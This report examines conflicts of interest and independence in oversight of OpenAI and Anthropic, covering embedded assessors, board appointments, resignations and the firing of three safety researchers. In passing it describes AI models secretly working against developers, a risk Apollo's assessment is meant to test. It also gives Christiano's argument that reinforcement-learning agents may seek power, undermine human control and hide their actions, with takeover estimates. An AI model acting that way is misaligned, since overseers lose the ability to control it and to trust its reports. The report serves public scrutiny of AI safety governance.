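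The blog thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of the four assignments. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It may set its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to give. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

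OpenAI wrote that it had developed protocols for these assessments with the assessors' input, partly to protect their "independence and integrity". The protocols reportedly include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. How well these measures work will depend on details such as how long a former employee must wait and whether a consulting contract counts as a job.

Many of the terms that assessors and journalists have described protect OpenAI's information rather than the assessors' independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which employees the team speaks to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's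 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

Apollo negotiated some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding only because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its own limits as an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful because readers can at least see where the reports have gaps.

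Apollo also has conflict rules of its own. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four:

- Apollo doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of that organisation.
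- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

No comparable rules are public for the committee's members. OpenAI hasn't published its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether Kolter has to report a Gray Swan contract or whether D'Angelo has to leave the room when the committee discusses a model that Poe will offer. Oddly, the public can read more about the conflicts of a six-person team on a four-month project than about those of the committee's members, who can halt a release.

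None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out, so that job stays with the committee.

### One definition of independence

AEF-1, a standard for organisations that test AI models, offers a way to compare these ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, wrote it, and METR has used the standard's checklist. Bak-Coleman quotes its main conditions, which are that the developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and that the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The checklist also includes a question about whether any evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor.

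By the standard AEF-1 sets for organisations, a committee member would be independent if OpenAI Group PBC didn't control their outside work or income and they had publicly disclosed every relevant tie. The forum didn't write AEF-1 for directors, who are insiders by definition, but it is a reasonable test of their other interests.

| Kind of tie | Example | Does the company have control? | Is the tie public? |
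|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 | No, the job has ended | Yes |
| Equity | Christiano says he has no OpenAI shares; Kolter probably owns part of Gray Swan | No | Christiano's statement is; Kolter's holding isn't |
| Customer | Gray Swan has tested an OpenAI model; Quora offers OpenAI's models on Poe | Only if the business depends heavily on OpenAI | Yes, but not the sums involved |
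| Grant | None known; a Foundation grant to the Alignment Research Center would be one | Only if the centre came to depend on it | Nothing to disclose so far |
| Former colleague | Christiano and METR; Nakasone and the National Security Agency | No | Yes, for anyone who looks up their careers |

None of the five clearly fails on control. Kolter and D'Angelo fall short on disclosure, because the public knows their business ties exist but not how much money they involve. Either could fix this with a short statement.

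However, AEF-1 is a lenient test. Bak-Coleman objects that its employment question covers only the developer's current employees, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers. An economist who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but his old job didn't appear on the report's AEF-1 checklist. A former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on current employment was "no". METR seems to have disclosed those talks, though the checklist didn't require it to.

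A stricter employment test wouldn't change the result for Christiano. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Even if Christiano had stayed at OpenAI until the last day of 2021, more than 56 months would have passed before he joined the Foundation's board. Time does little to weaken his connection to METR, though, because people tend to stay attached to what they helped start.

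Ownership can also give assessors a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still has it, but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. A committee member who reads Goodfire's findings should know about both companies' interest in Goodfire.

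OpenAI once promised stricter rules for its nonprofit's directors than the 2025 memorandum requires. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, most of the directors were to be independent, with limits on their financial stakes and on voting where they might have a conflict.

Grants are harder to judge because the Foundation can fund organisations that evaluate the company's models. In April 2026, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was awaiting a decision on a Foundation grant for its work on detecting pathogens while its AI team assessed GPT-5.5. SecureBio has separate leadership and budgets for the two teams, and there is no sign that the grant affected the assessment, but the AI team's managers knew about the application. AEF-1 would allow this arrangement if SecureBio disclosed it and didn't depend on the money. Apollo's rule against outside grants would forbid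 it if the Foundation and the company count as one organisation.

Apollo's rule on financial interests would be much harder to apply to the committee. Apollo can replace one person on an evaluation. If Gray Swan had a large contract with OpenAI, the same rule would keep Kolter out of every decision about OpenAI's models, which is nearly all the committee does. Gray Swan would have to give up the contract, or Kolter would have to give up his stake in the company or the chair.

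## Earlier cases in which people resigned or stepped aside

In 2024, Christiano was a trustee of a body that helps choose the directors of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He gave up that seat when he joined the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. In 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but kept his CAISI post. Several other people in this small field have held, or nearly held, two posts with conflicting interests, and most of them resigned from one.

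### Two departures from Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people other than investors would choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the Trust as five "financially disinterested" people who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a minority of the board at first and eventually a majority. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority.

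A trustee has less direct power than a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The Trust acts through the directors it picks, and Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the Trust might have no real power over stockholders, and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the size of that supermajority.

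Jason Matheny and Christiano were among the first five trustees, and both had left by the following April. Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to a note from Anthropic that Stein-Perlman quoted under his post.

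The word "preempt" suggests that no conflict had yet occurred. That same month, Politico reported that RAND had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, so RAND's influence on AI policy was already under scrutiny. Anthropic didn't link the departure to that scrutiny, and the timing may be a coincidence.

The note was vaguer about Christiano. Anthropic wrote that he left in April 2024 to become Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and didn't mention a conflict. He told TIME by email that he had resigned before taking the job. A conflict of interest is still by far the most likely reason. The Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. Under Anthropic's safety policy at the time, the trustees were supposed to receive the results of the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and quarterly reports on how well it was following the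 policy. If he had held both posts, he would have received Anthropic's test results for a model and then supervised the government's tests of the same model.

Anthropic was slow to tell the public. Stein-Perlman, who follows the company closely, learned only in May 2024 that Matheny had left about five months earlier. Another reader had to ask whether Christiano was still a trustee.

The resignations also hurt the Trust. Matheny and Christiano were its two specialists in AI safety, as Stein-Perlman pointed out, and it didn't announce a new trustee until June 2025. The people it has appointed since then come from national security, law, economics and physics, and none is an AI safety researcher. This is probably the best practical argument for letting Christiano recuse himself in 2026, because a rule that forces experts to choose between roles can leave an oversight body without any experts.

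### Why 2024 and 2026 might differ

The rule that lets an agency make an employee give up an outside post fits his 2024 government job better than his 2026 one, because the 2024 job was bigger. As head of AI safety at a testing institute, he could hardly have stayed out of everything to do with Anthropic, one of the few companies whose models the Institute would test. His 2026 role is advisory, so it is easier to keep him off such work.

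The order of events also differed. In 2024 the government was hiring Christiano and could have told him to leave the Trust before he started. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was recruiting someone who already worked for the government. CAISI then had to either accept the recusal or risk losing an adviser it had relied on under two administrations.

Financially, though, the conflict Christiano gave up in 2024 seems much smaller than the one he took on in 2026 through the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Section 208 applies to trustees as well as directors, but the Trust's shares in Anthropic have no economic value, as Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees hold no equity, and Anthropic compensates them only for "their time and service", so a trustee's financial conflict would probably have been limited to his pay.

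He also has more influence over the company now, because he can vote to halt a release himself instead of only helping to choose directors.

There is no public evidence that the difference is due to the change of administration or to a more relaxed attitude at the renamed agency. Christiano, the Foundation and CAISI don't appear to have compared the two decisions, and it isn't known whether government lawyers required Christiano to resign in 2024 or he resigned because he thought it right.

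Resigning may not have ended the 2024 conflict immediately. He may have needed an official's permission to work on tests of Anthropic's models until April 2025, under the impartiality rule's one-year limit. That depends on whether the Trust and the company count as one organisation, which is debatable. The US and British institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, within that year. No recusal or authorisation for him from that period seems to be public.

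### Current trustees with government ties

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and current trustee who joined in October 2026, is a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, according to Kahn. Neither JASON nor Anthropic seems to have announced a recusal.

His conflict looks milder than Christiano's. JASON writes studies and doesn't routinely test AI models. But the government could ask it to study the security of frontier AI, and much of its work is classified, so outsiders might never find out. He could resolve most of the conflict by promising to recuse himself from any JASON study of frontier AI developers, and he would give up very little.

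Stubbs did give up a different advisory post. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that he had been the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped staff and students get access to models including Anthropic's Claude. The faculty announced his departure on 1 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his new seat. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, which might well discuss whether to keep paying for Claude. To succeed him as adviser, the faculty chose Douglas Finkbeiner, who had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. If the change was meant to separate advice on AI from ties to one supplier, it didn't work very well, but neither Stubbs nor Harvard has said that was the purpose.

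The other trustees in late 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Richard Fontaine. None has a publicly known post advising a government on AI. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said he had previously served four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

Matheny left the Trust because RAND's policy work might raise conflicts, but Anthropic treated Fontaine's similar background as a reason to welcome him. Fontaine is the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that also works on AI policy. RAND is far larger and does much more government-funded research, which may be why the two men acted differently. Each trustee may also judge his own conflicts, and Matheny may have been stricter.

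A trustee can also move in the opposite direction, to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) noted that he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, which published its final report in June 2025, so that role seems to have ended before he became a trustee. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that he took over the company's relations with governments during a dispute with the Pentagon and fights over export controls.

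Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic's management to joining it in about seven months. The move was legal, and he clearly had to resign from the Trust. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed when the talks about his new job began, or whether he stayed out of Trust business during them. The same questions apply to Christiano's talks with the Foundation.

### Karnofsky's grant and his family ties

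Long before 2026, an OpenAI conflict disclosure listed Christiano as one of someone else's conflicts of interest. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support*, the grant-maker expected in return that Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and it thought this partnership would do more good than the money itself.

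On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Christiano and her brother Dario were OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. If Karnofsky had judged OpenAI's safety research to be poor, he would have been criticising his housemates' work and his own organisation's grant.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflicts of interest on its page about the grant so that readers could take them into account, but it didn't announce any decisions from which Karnofsky would recuse himself. The disclosure was unusually frank for this field and covered friendships and living arrangements that conflict policies usually miss. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that OpenAI staff had reviewed the page before publication.

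It is less certain how closely the grant and the board seat were linked. Karnofsky later described the seat as part of the grant. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, remembered Sam Altman's attitude as closer to a friendly invitation than a sale. The difference affects how one sees the conflict of interest, because a director who owes his seat to a grant represents the donor to some extent, while an invited director might have joined without the grant.

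Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with her brother and several colleagues. He reportedly cited the potential conflict this created. The grant's three years were also over, so his seat may have been due to end anyway. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full explanation, and the reason usually given comes from later accounts.

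His relationship with Amodei had not forced him out earlier, even though she worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020 and he was helping to supervise his partner's employer during those years. Most boards would regard that as a serious conflict. It seems to have become unacceptable only when she started running a competitor, perhaps because directors hear plans that would be useful to a rival.

### Hoffman's investments and Musk's exit

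Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. In his announcement on LinkedIn, he said he wanted to avoid conflicts between his board seat and his investments in companies that would build on OpenAI's technology. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, and in 2022 he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing its own chatbot.

Recusal would have worked badly for him. OpenAI's prices, release dates and choice of products could all affect the start-ups he invested in, so he would have had to leave the room for much of the board's business. Recusal is easier for Christiano, because most of what OpenAI's boards discuss has no direct connection with CAISI.

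But Hoffman had another large conflict for years before he left. He sat on the board of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and his charitable foundation was an early investor in OpenAI's business. He gave the start-ups as his reason for leaving. His exit does not show that OpenAI's old board had a strict standard, since the board had accepted a director of OpenAI's largest investor.

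Elon Musk's earlier departure from OpenAI's board gives some reason to doubt announced explanations in general. When he left in February 2018, OpenAI cited a potential future conflict with Tesla's work on AI. In 2024, after Musk sued, OpenAI said he had wanted control of the organisation or a merger with Tesla, and left when he got neither. The conflict with Tesla was real, but it was clearly not the only reason he left. A conflict of interest is a polite reason to give for leaving a board, and neither side has much incentive to correct it.

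### Hogarth's terms in Britain

Ian Hogarth kept his public post. His conflict ran in the opposite direction from Christiano's, because he was an investor who went into government. Britain appointed him in June 2023 to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and is now called the AI Security Institute. Like CAISI, it tests frontier models. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, one of three developers that had promised the British government early access to their models.

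The government dealt with this mainly by having him sell investments. According to reports at the time, he agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. Only the outline of the terms is public. A complete, dated list of his sales would have shown whether he still had a stake when the first tests began, but none seems to be available.

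Selling shares resolves a conflict of interest much better than recusal does, provided the investor actually sells them. After the sale, he gains nothing from a favourable test result, and nobody has to monitor which meetings he attends. He may still feel warmly towards founders he once backed, but that is a weaker influence. Christiano has no equivalent option, because he could end a conflict of duty only by leaving one of the two organisations.

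### The cases compared

| Person | Two roles | Remedy | Who announced it | How much they published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, 2017 | OpenAI director; head of its funder, with close personal ties to staff | Disclosure | Open Philanthropy | The grant, his engagement and his housemates |
| Elon Musk, 2018 | OpenAI director; head of Tesla | Left OpenAI's board | OpenAI | A brief reason, which OpenAI later expanded considerably |
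| Holden Karnofsky, 2021 | OpenAI director; husband of Anthropic's co-founder | Left OpenAI's board | Unclear | Little; the reason comes from later accounts |
| Reid Hoffman, 2023 | OpenAI director; investor in AI companies | Left OpenAI's board | Hoffman | A short personal statement |
| Ian Hogarth, 2023 | Chair of Britain's AI taskforce; investor in AI companies | Sale of some holdings, as reported | British government | An outline of the terms |
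| Jason Matheny, 2023 | Anthropic trustee; head of RAND | Left the Trust | Anthropic, months later | One sentence, which mentions conflicts |
| Paul Christiano, 2024 | Anthropic trustee; incoming head of AI safety at the US institute | Left the Trust | Anthropic; Christiano confirmed it by email | One sentence, which mentions only the new job |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | OpenAI Foundation director; CAISI adviser | Recusal at CAISI | OpenAI Foundation | One sentence |
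| Christopher Stubbs, 2026 | Anthropic trustee; member of JASON | None known | Nobody | His membership only |

In five of the nine cases, the person left the company's oversight body. Three of those five involved a rival AI business or investments in AI companies, and a director in that position may have to miss so many discussions that there is little point in staying. The other two, Matheny's resignation and Christiano's in 2024, involved public policy or government work and are the closest precedents for Christiano's present position. None of the earlier cases combined a seat on the board that controls an AI company with a continuing post at the government body that tests its models.

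That makes the 2026 arrangement unusual, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement is wrong. The nine cases are few and probably a biased sample, because a resignation is visible in public lists of directors, while a recusal from an agenda item is recorded only in the minutes. Many successful recusals may have gone unnoticed, along with some that failed. The resignations also don't show that the people who left had been unable to judge fairly.

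The published reasons give little detail in nearly every case, and they usually come from an organisation that wanted to look good. The fullest disclosure in the table is still the oldest, in which a grant-maker described its own director's engagement and housemates.

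## Whether a safety director can speak and judge independently

Recusal keeps directors out of particular decisions, but it does not protect their freedom to criticise the organisation in public. OpenAI's leaders argued over that freedom in October 2023, when Helen Toner, a director of the nonprofit, published a research paper that Sam Altman thought would harm OpenAI.

### Toner's paper

Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote *Decoding Intentions* with two co-authors. They asked how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. Part of their answer was costly signals, meaning actions that require a sacrifice someone insincere wouldn't make. In one example, they compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, writing that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have pushed competitors into cutting corners, whereas Anthropic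 had sent a costly signal by holding back its own chatbot.

That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he told colleagues that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. A person familiar with his view told The New Yorker that he admitted handling the attempt to remove her clumsily but denied manipulating the board.

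The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees threatened to quit, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. The directors had other grievances, so the paper alone does not explain her departure. In a 2024 podcast quoted in Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, she said nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before its launch. Adam D'Angelo, who also voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat and now serves on the Safety and Security Committee with Christiano.

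Altman's objection had some merit, because nonprofit directors usually take concerns to the rest of the board or to managers first. They have access that outside critics lack and can often fix more in private. But Toner owed her loyalty to the nonprofit, and the company's reputation mattered to the nonprofit only as far as it served the mission. Forbidding directors from ever saying that a competitor behaved better would also make them much less useful as independent voices.

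### Christiano's warning

On the day he joined, Christiano published a much starker warning than Toner's. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track, and that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

His argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will do all the work of AI research, which he thought could take from several months to several years. Better systems would then produce still better ones, and within six months algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected the result to be superintelligence.

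According to Christiano, AI agents trained with reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but said these numbers expressed his beliefs and were not the output of a precise model.

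He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, which is slightly at odds with his naming OpenAI among the developers that are not on track. He probably meant that no developer can fix the problem alone, since he also called for coordination between developers and between countries. The headline on Raj's report lost that distinction and had him saying that the "firm" was not doing enough, which somewhat supports Altman's point about the weight of a director's words.

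OpenAI doesn't appear to have objected in public. When it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". This is good evidence that OpenAI will tolerate a director expressing general alarm, but weaker evidence that he could publish what Toner published. OpenAI knew his views when it chose him, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently written a post about rapid self-improvement that Christiano said resonated with him. Unlike Toner, Christiano did not compare OpenAI unfavourably with a named competitor. He would face a harder test if he concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were better, or that OpenAI had released a particular model too early.

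He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took these issues. Outsiders can't check that judgement, and he made it on his first day.

Christiano discussed his public communication in notes to readers of the statement, and those who replied understood him to be writing more softly because he is a director. One thought this useful to know because people could estimate what he would otherwise have written. Another found it funny that he had chosen to soften his tone just after front-page stories about AI agents breaking the law. A third thought the statement was stark compared with his earlier writing, and suggested that the growing danger had affected his tone more than the board seat had.

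His later remarks fit that last view. In November, press reports put his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. If September's 4% referred to the same risk, he more than doubled his public estimate after two months on the board. A director under pressure to reassure people would be unlikely to do that, though his private estimate may have been higher still.

### The agreement he signed in 2021

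OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper made its terms public in May 2024, in a description that Willison (2024) reproduced. The promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose all the shares they had already earned, likely worth millions of dollars.

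Christiano signed the standard agreement when he left in 2021. He didn't address this publicly until September 2026, when a reader of his statement asked about it. He replied with a timeline and an explanation, and disputed a critic's account of the agreement's legal and practical effect. According to that account, the agreement also banned former employees from interfering with OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors. One reader had taken his silence as evidence that he might not blow the whistle when it mattered. Another, who had shared that worry, found his explanation fairly reasonable.

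In 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had already listed him among people who might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. A canary here is a public statement that one is free to speak, so silence from someone expected to make it is a warning. By the authors' count, seven people had said publicly that the terms did not bind them. Holden Karnofsky confirmed that he had not signed. The authors removed Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, from the list after she reported that OpenAI had recently released her from the terms.

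Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, but OpenAI began releasing most former employees from the agreement only in late May, after Piper's report. So for some weeks, the official responsible for AI safety at the body that would test OpenAI's models was presumably bound by a promise never to criticise OpenAI, and the public didn't know.

The promise probably had little practical effect. By his account, OpenAI had no shares of his to take away by then, and the institute had not yet signed its testing agreement with the company. But a conscientious person may feel bound by a promise even if nobody can enforce it. The secrecy was arguably worse than the promise, because anyone reading a mild government comment on OpenAI would have had no reason to ask about such a promise. After whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Senator Chuck Grassley raised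 a related concern, writing to Altman that OpenAI's agreements might be stifling employees who wanted to make legally protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

If OpenAI released Christiano from his agreement in 2024, along with most other former employees, his two years of silence afterwards are harder to explain than his signing it. A government official who tests a company's models has reason to avoid commenting on it publicly, but one sentence in his September statement would have settled the matter.

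The Foundation doesn't appear to have published any rule on what its directors may say during or after their time on the board. The 2024 list suggested that former directors might have signed similar agreements, and named Toner as a possible case. She has criticised Altman openly since then, so she either never signed one or no longer feels bound by it.

### Can insiders and outsiders divide the work?

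One former OpenAI researcher responded to Christiano's appointment by resigning from Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. The researcher argued that affiliation with OpenAI had led people in the field, including Christiano and the researcher, to behave in "low-integrity ways". In the researcher's view, AI companies have captured much of the safety community, and undoing this starts with speaking honestly about what the companies are doing. The researcher thought Christiano had in effect committed himself not to do so by joining the board.

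The non-disparagement agreement is a good example of what the researcher had in mind, since people who cared about honesty signed it and kept it secret. But Christiano's conduct since September doesn't fit the prediction very well. He has said publicly that OpenAI is not on track, which is fairly plain speech for a director. Beyond that, the prediction is hard to test, because the worst loss of candour would be in what he decided not to write.

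Another reader answered that Christiano had already given up most of his public voice when he went into government, so he might as well join OpenAI too. This reader thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and argue from the inside, even if they could say less in public, while others stay independent and speak freely. Someone else replied that it was crazy that people had to choose, and asked who was left outside with views like Christiano's, but nobody could name a close substitute.

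A division of labour also requires insiders to share information with outsiders. Independent researchers can say what they like, but they know much less about unreleased models than the people who build and oversee them, so their criticism is useful only if somebody inside tells them enough. Three weeks after Christiano joined the board, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over this kind of contact.

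### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

OpenAI's security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in September 2026 and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The security team found that some of them had sent the researcher disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

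A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In it, they denied being the source of a press leak about new model designs and gave their side of what had happened. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quoted posts in which they described what OpenAI had told them.

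| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR during its Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
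| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | No specific reason reported | She opened a sensitive email by accident, through inbox access OpenAI had given her for recruiting, and reported it within minutes |

They asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside assessors and to keep its models' reasoning monitorable. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour, but some new designs would make it harder to read. The three also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

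OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its "research leaders", which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, and agreed that keeping models monitorable needs an industry-wide commitment. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

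The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have serious findings that it can't publish for legal reasons or out of respect for the employees' privacy. The researchers' account is much more detailed, but they may have left things out or may not know everything OpenAI found. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that OpenAI would endorse their recommendations whether or not it supported them, so its endorsement is weak evidence of support. He wanted OpenAI to show through a sacrifice or some other credible signal that employees could still speak up, which is close to what Toner and her co-authors had recommended three years earlier.

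The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have replied publicly. It isn't known whether the committee met the three, asked to see the investigation or had any say in the dismissals. Managers normally handle hiring and firing, and a committee of part-time directors would be unwise to argue about an employee's conduct in public. The committee may have asked hard questions in private, so its public silence is weak evidence that it did nothing.

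The silence still does harm, because the committee depends on employees to tell it what managers haven't. The three wrote to the body that is supposed to oversee the company, and the only public answer came from the company's management. An employee with a similar worry would reasonably conclude that writing to the committee is no protection.

The committee could have dealt with the request for rules without taking sides on the dismissals. Anthropic, for example, had just told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, the Wall Street Journal reported. With a similar rule at OpenAI, Korbak would have known what he could share. OpenAI kept its promise on embedded assessors by announcing them in November, but there is no public record of the committee's part in it.

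Christiano would have had some difficulty judging the dismissals independently, because METR grew out of his own organisation and Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over contact with METR. Balesni, writing with the others, also said he had discussed his work with unnamed "board members". If Christiano was one of them, he would be a witness as well as an overseer, but nothing public shows that he was. News coverage of the dismissals quotes managers, politicians and the researchers, but doesn't seem to include a comment from any committee member.

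### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said in response to the first reports that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what information the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

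"Whistleblower" is an awkward word for the three. Whistleblowers usually disclose something their employer wants to hide, but the three say they were doing their jobs and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. A promise to protect whistleblowers might therefore not cover an engineer whose ordinary work involves talking to METR.

Another part of the lawmakers' letter concerns the committee more directly. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Casar had already asked OpenAI about the attack, and the lawmakers complained that its 31 August reply didn't mention these warnings.

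If that account is accurate, the committee should have heard about the warnings long before Congress did. Christiano wasn't on the board then, but he is now one of the people who could ask why the warnings went no further, if that is what happened. The lawmakers addressed their questions to Altman, not the Foundation's directors. No answer from OpenAI or the committee seems to be public, and a letter from individual members of Congress doesn't oblige a company to reply.

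### A lawsuit that quotes his words

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses them of misleading the public about their safeguards and creating a public nuisance, and asks for an injunction and civil penalties. No court has tested these allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) included OpenAI's earlier statements about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had called a "warning shot", but gave no response from the company to the suit.

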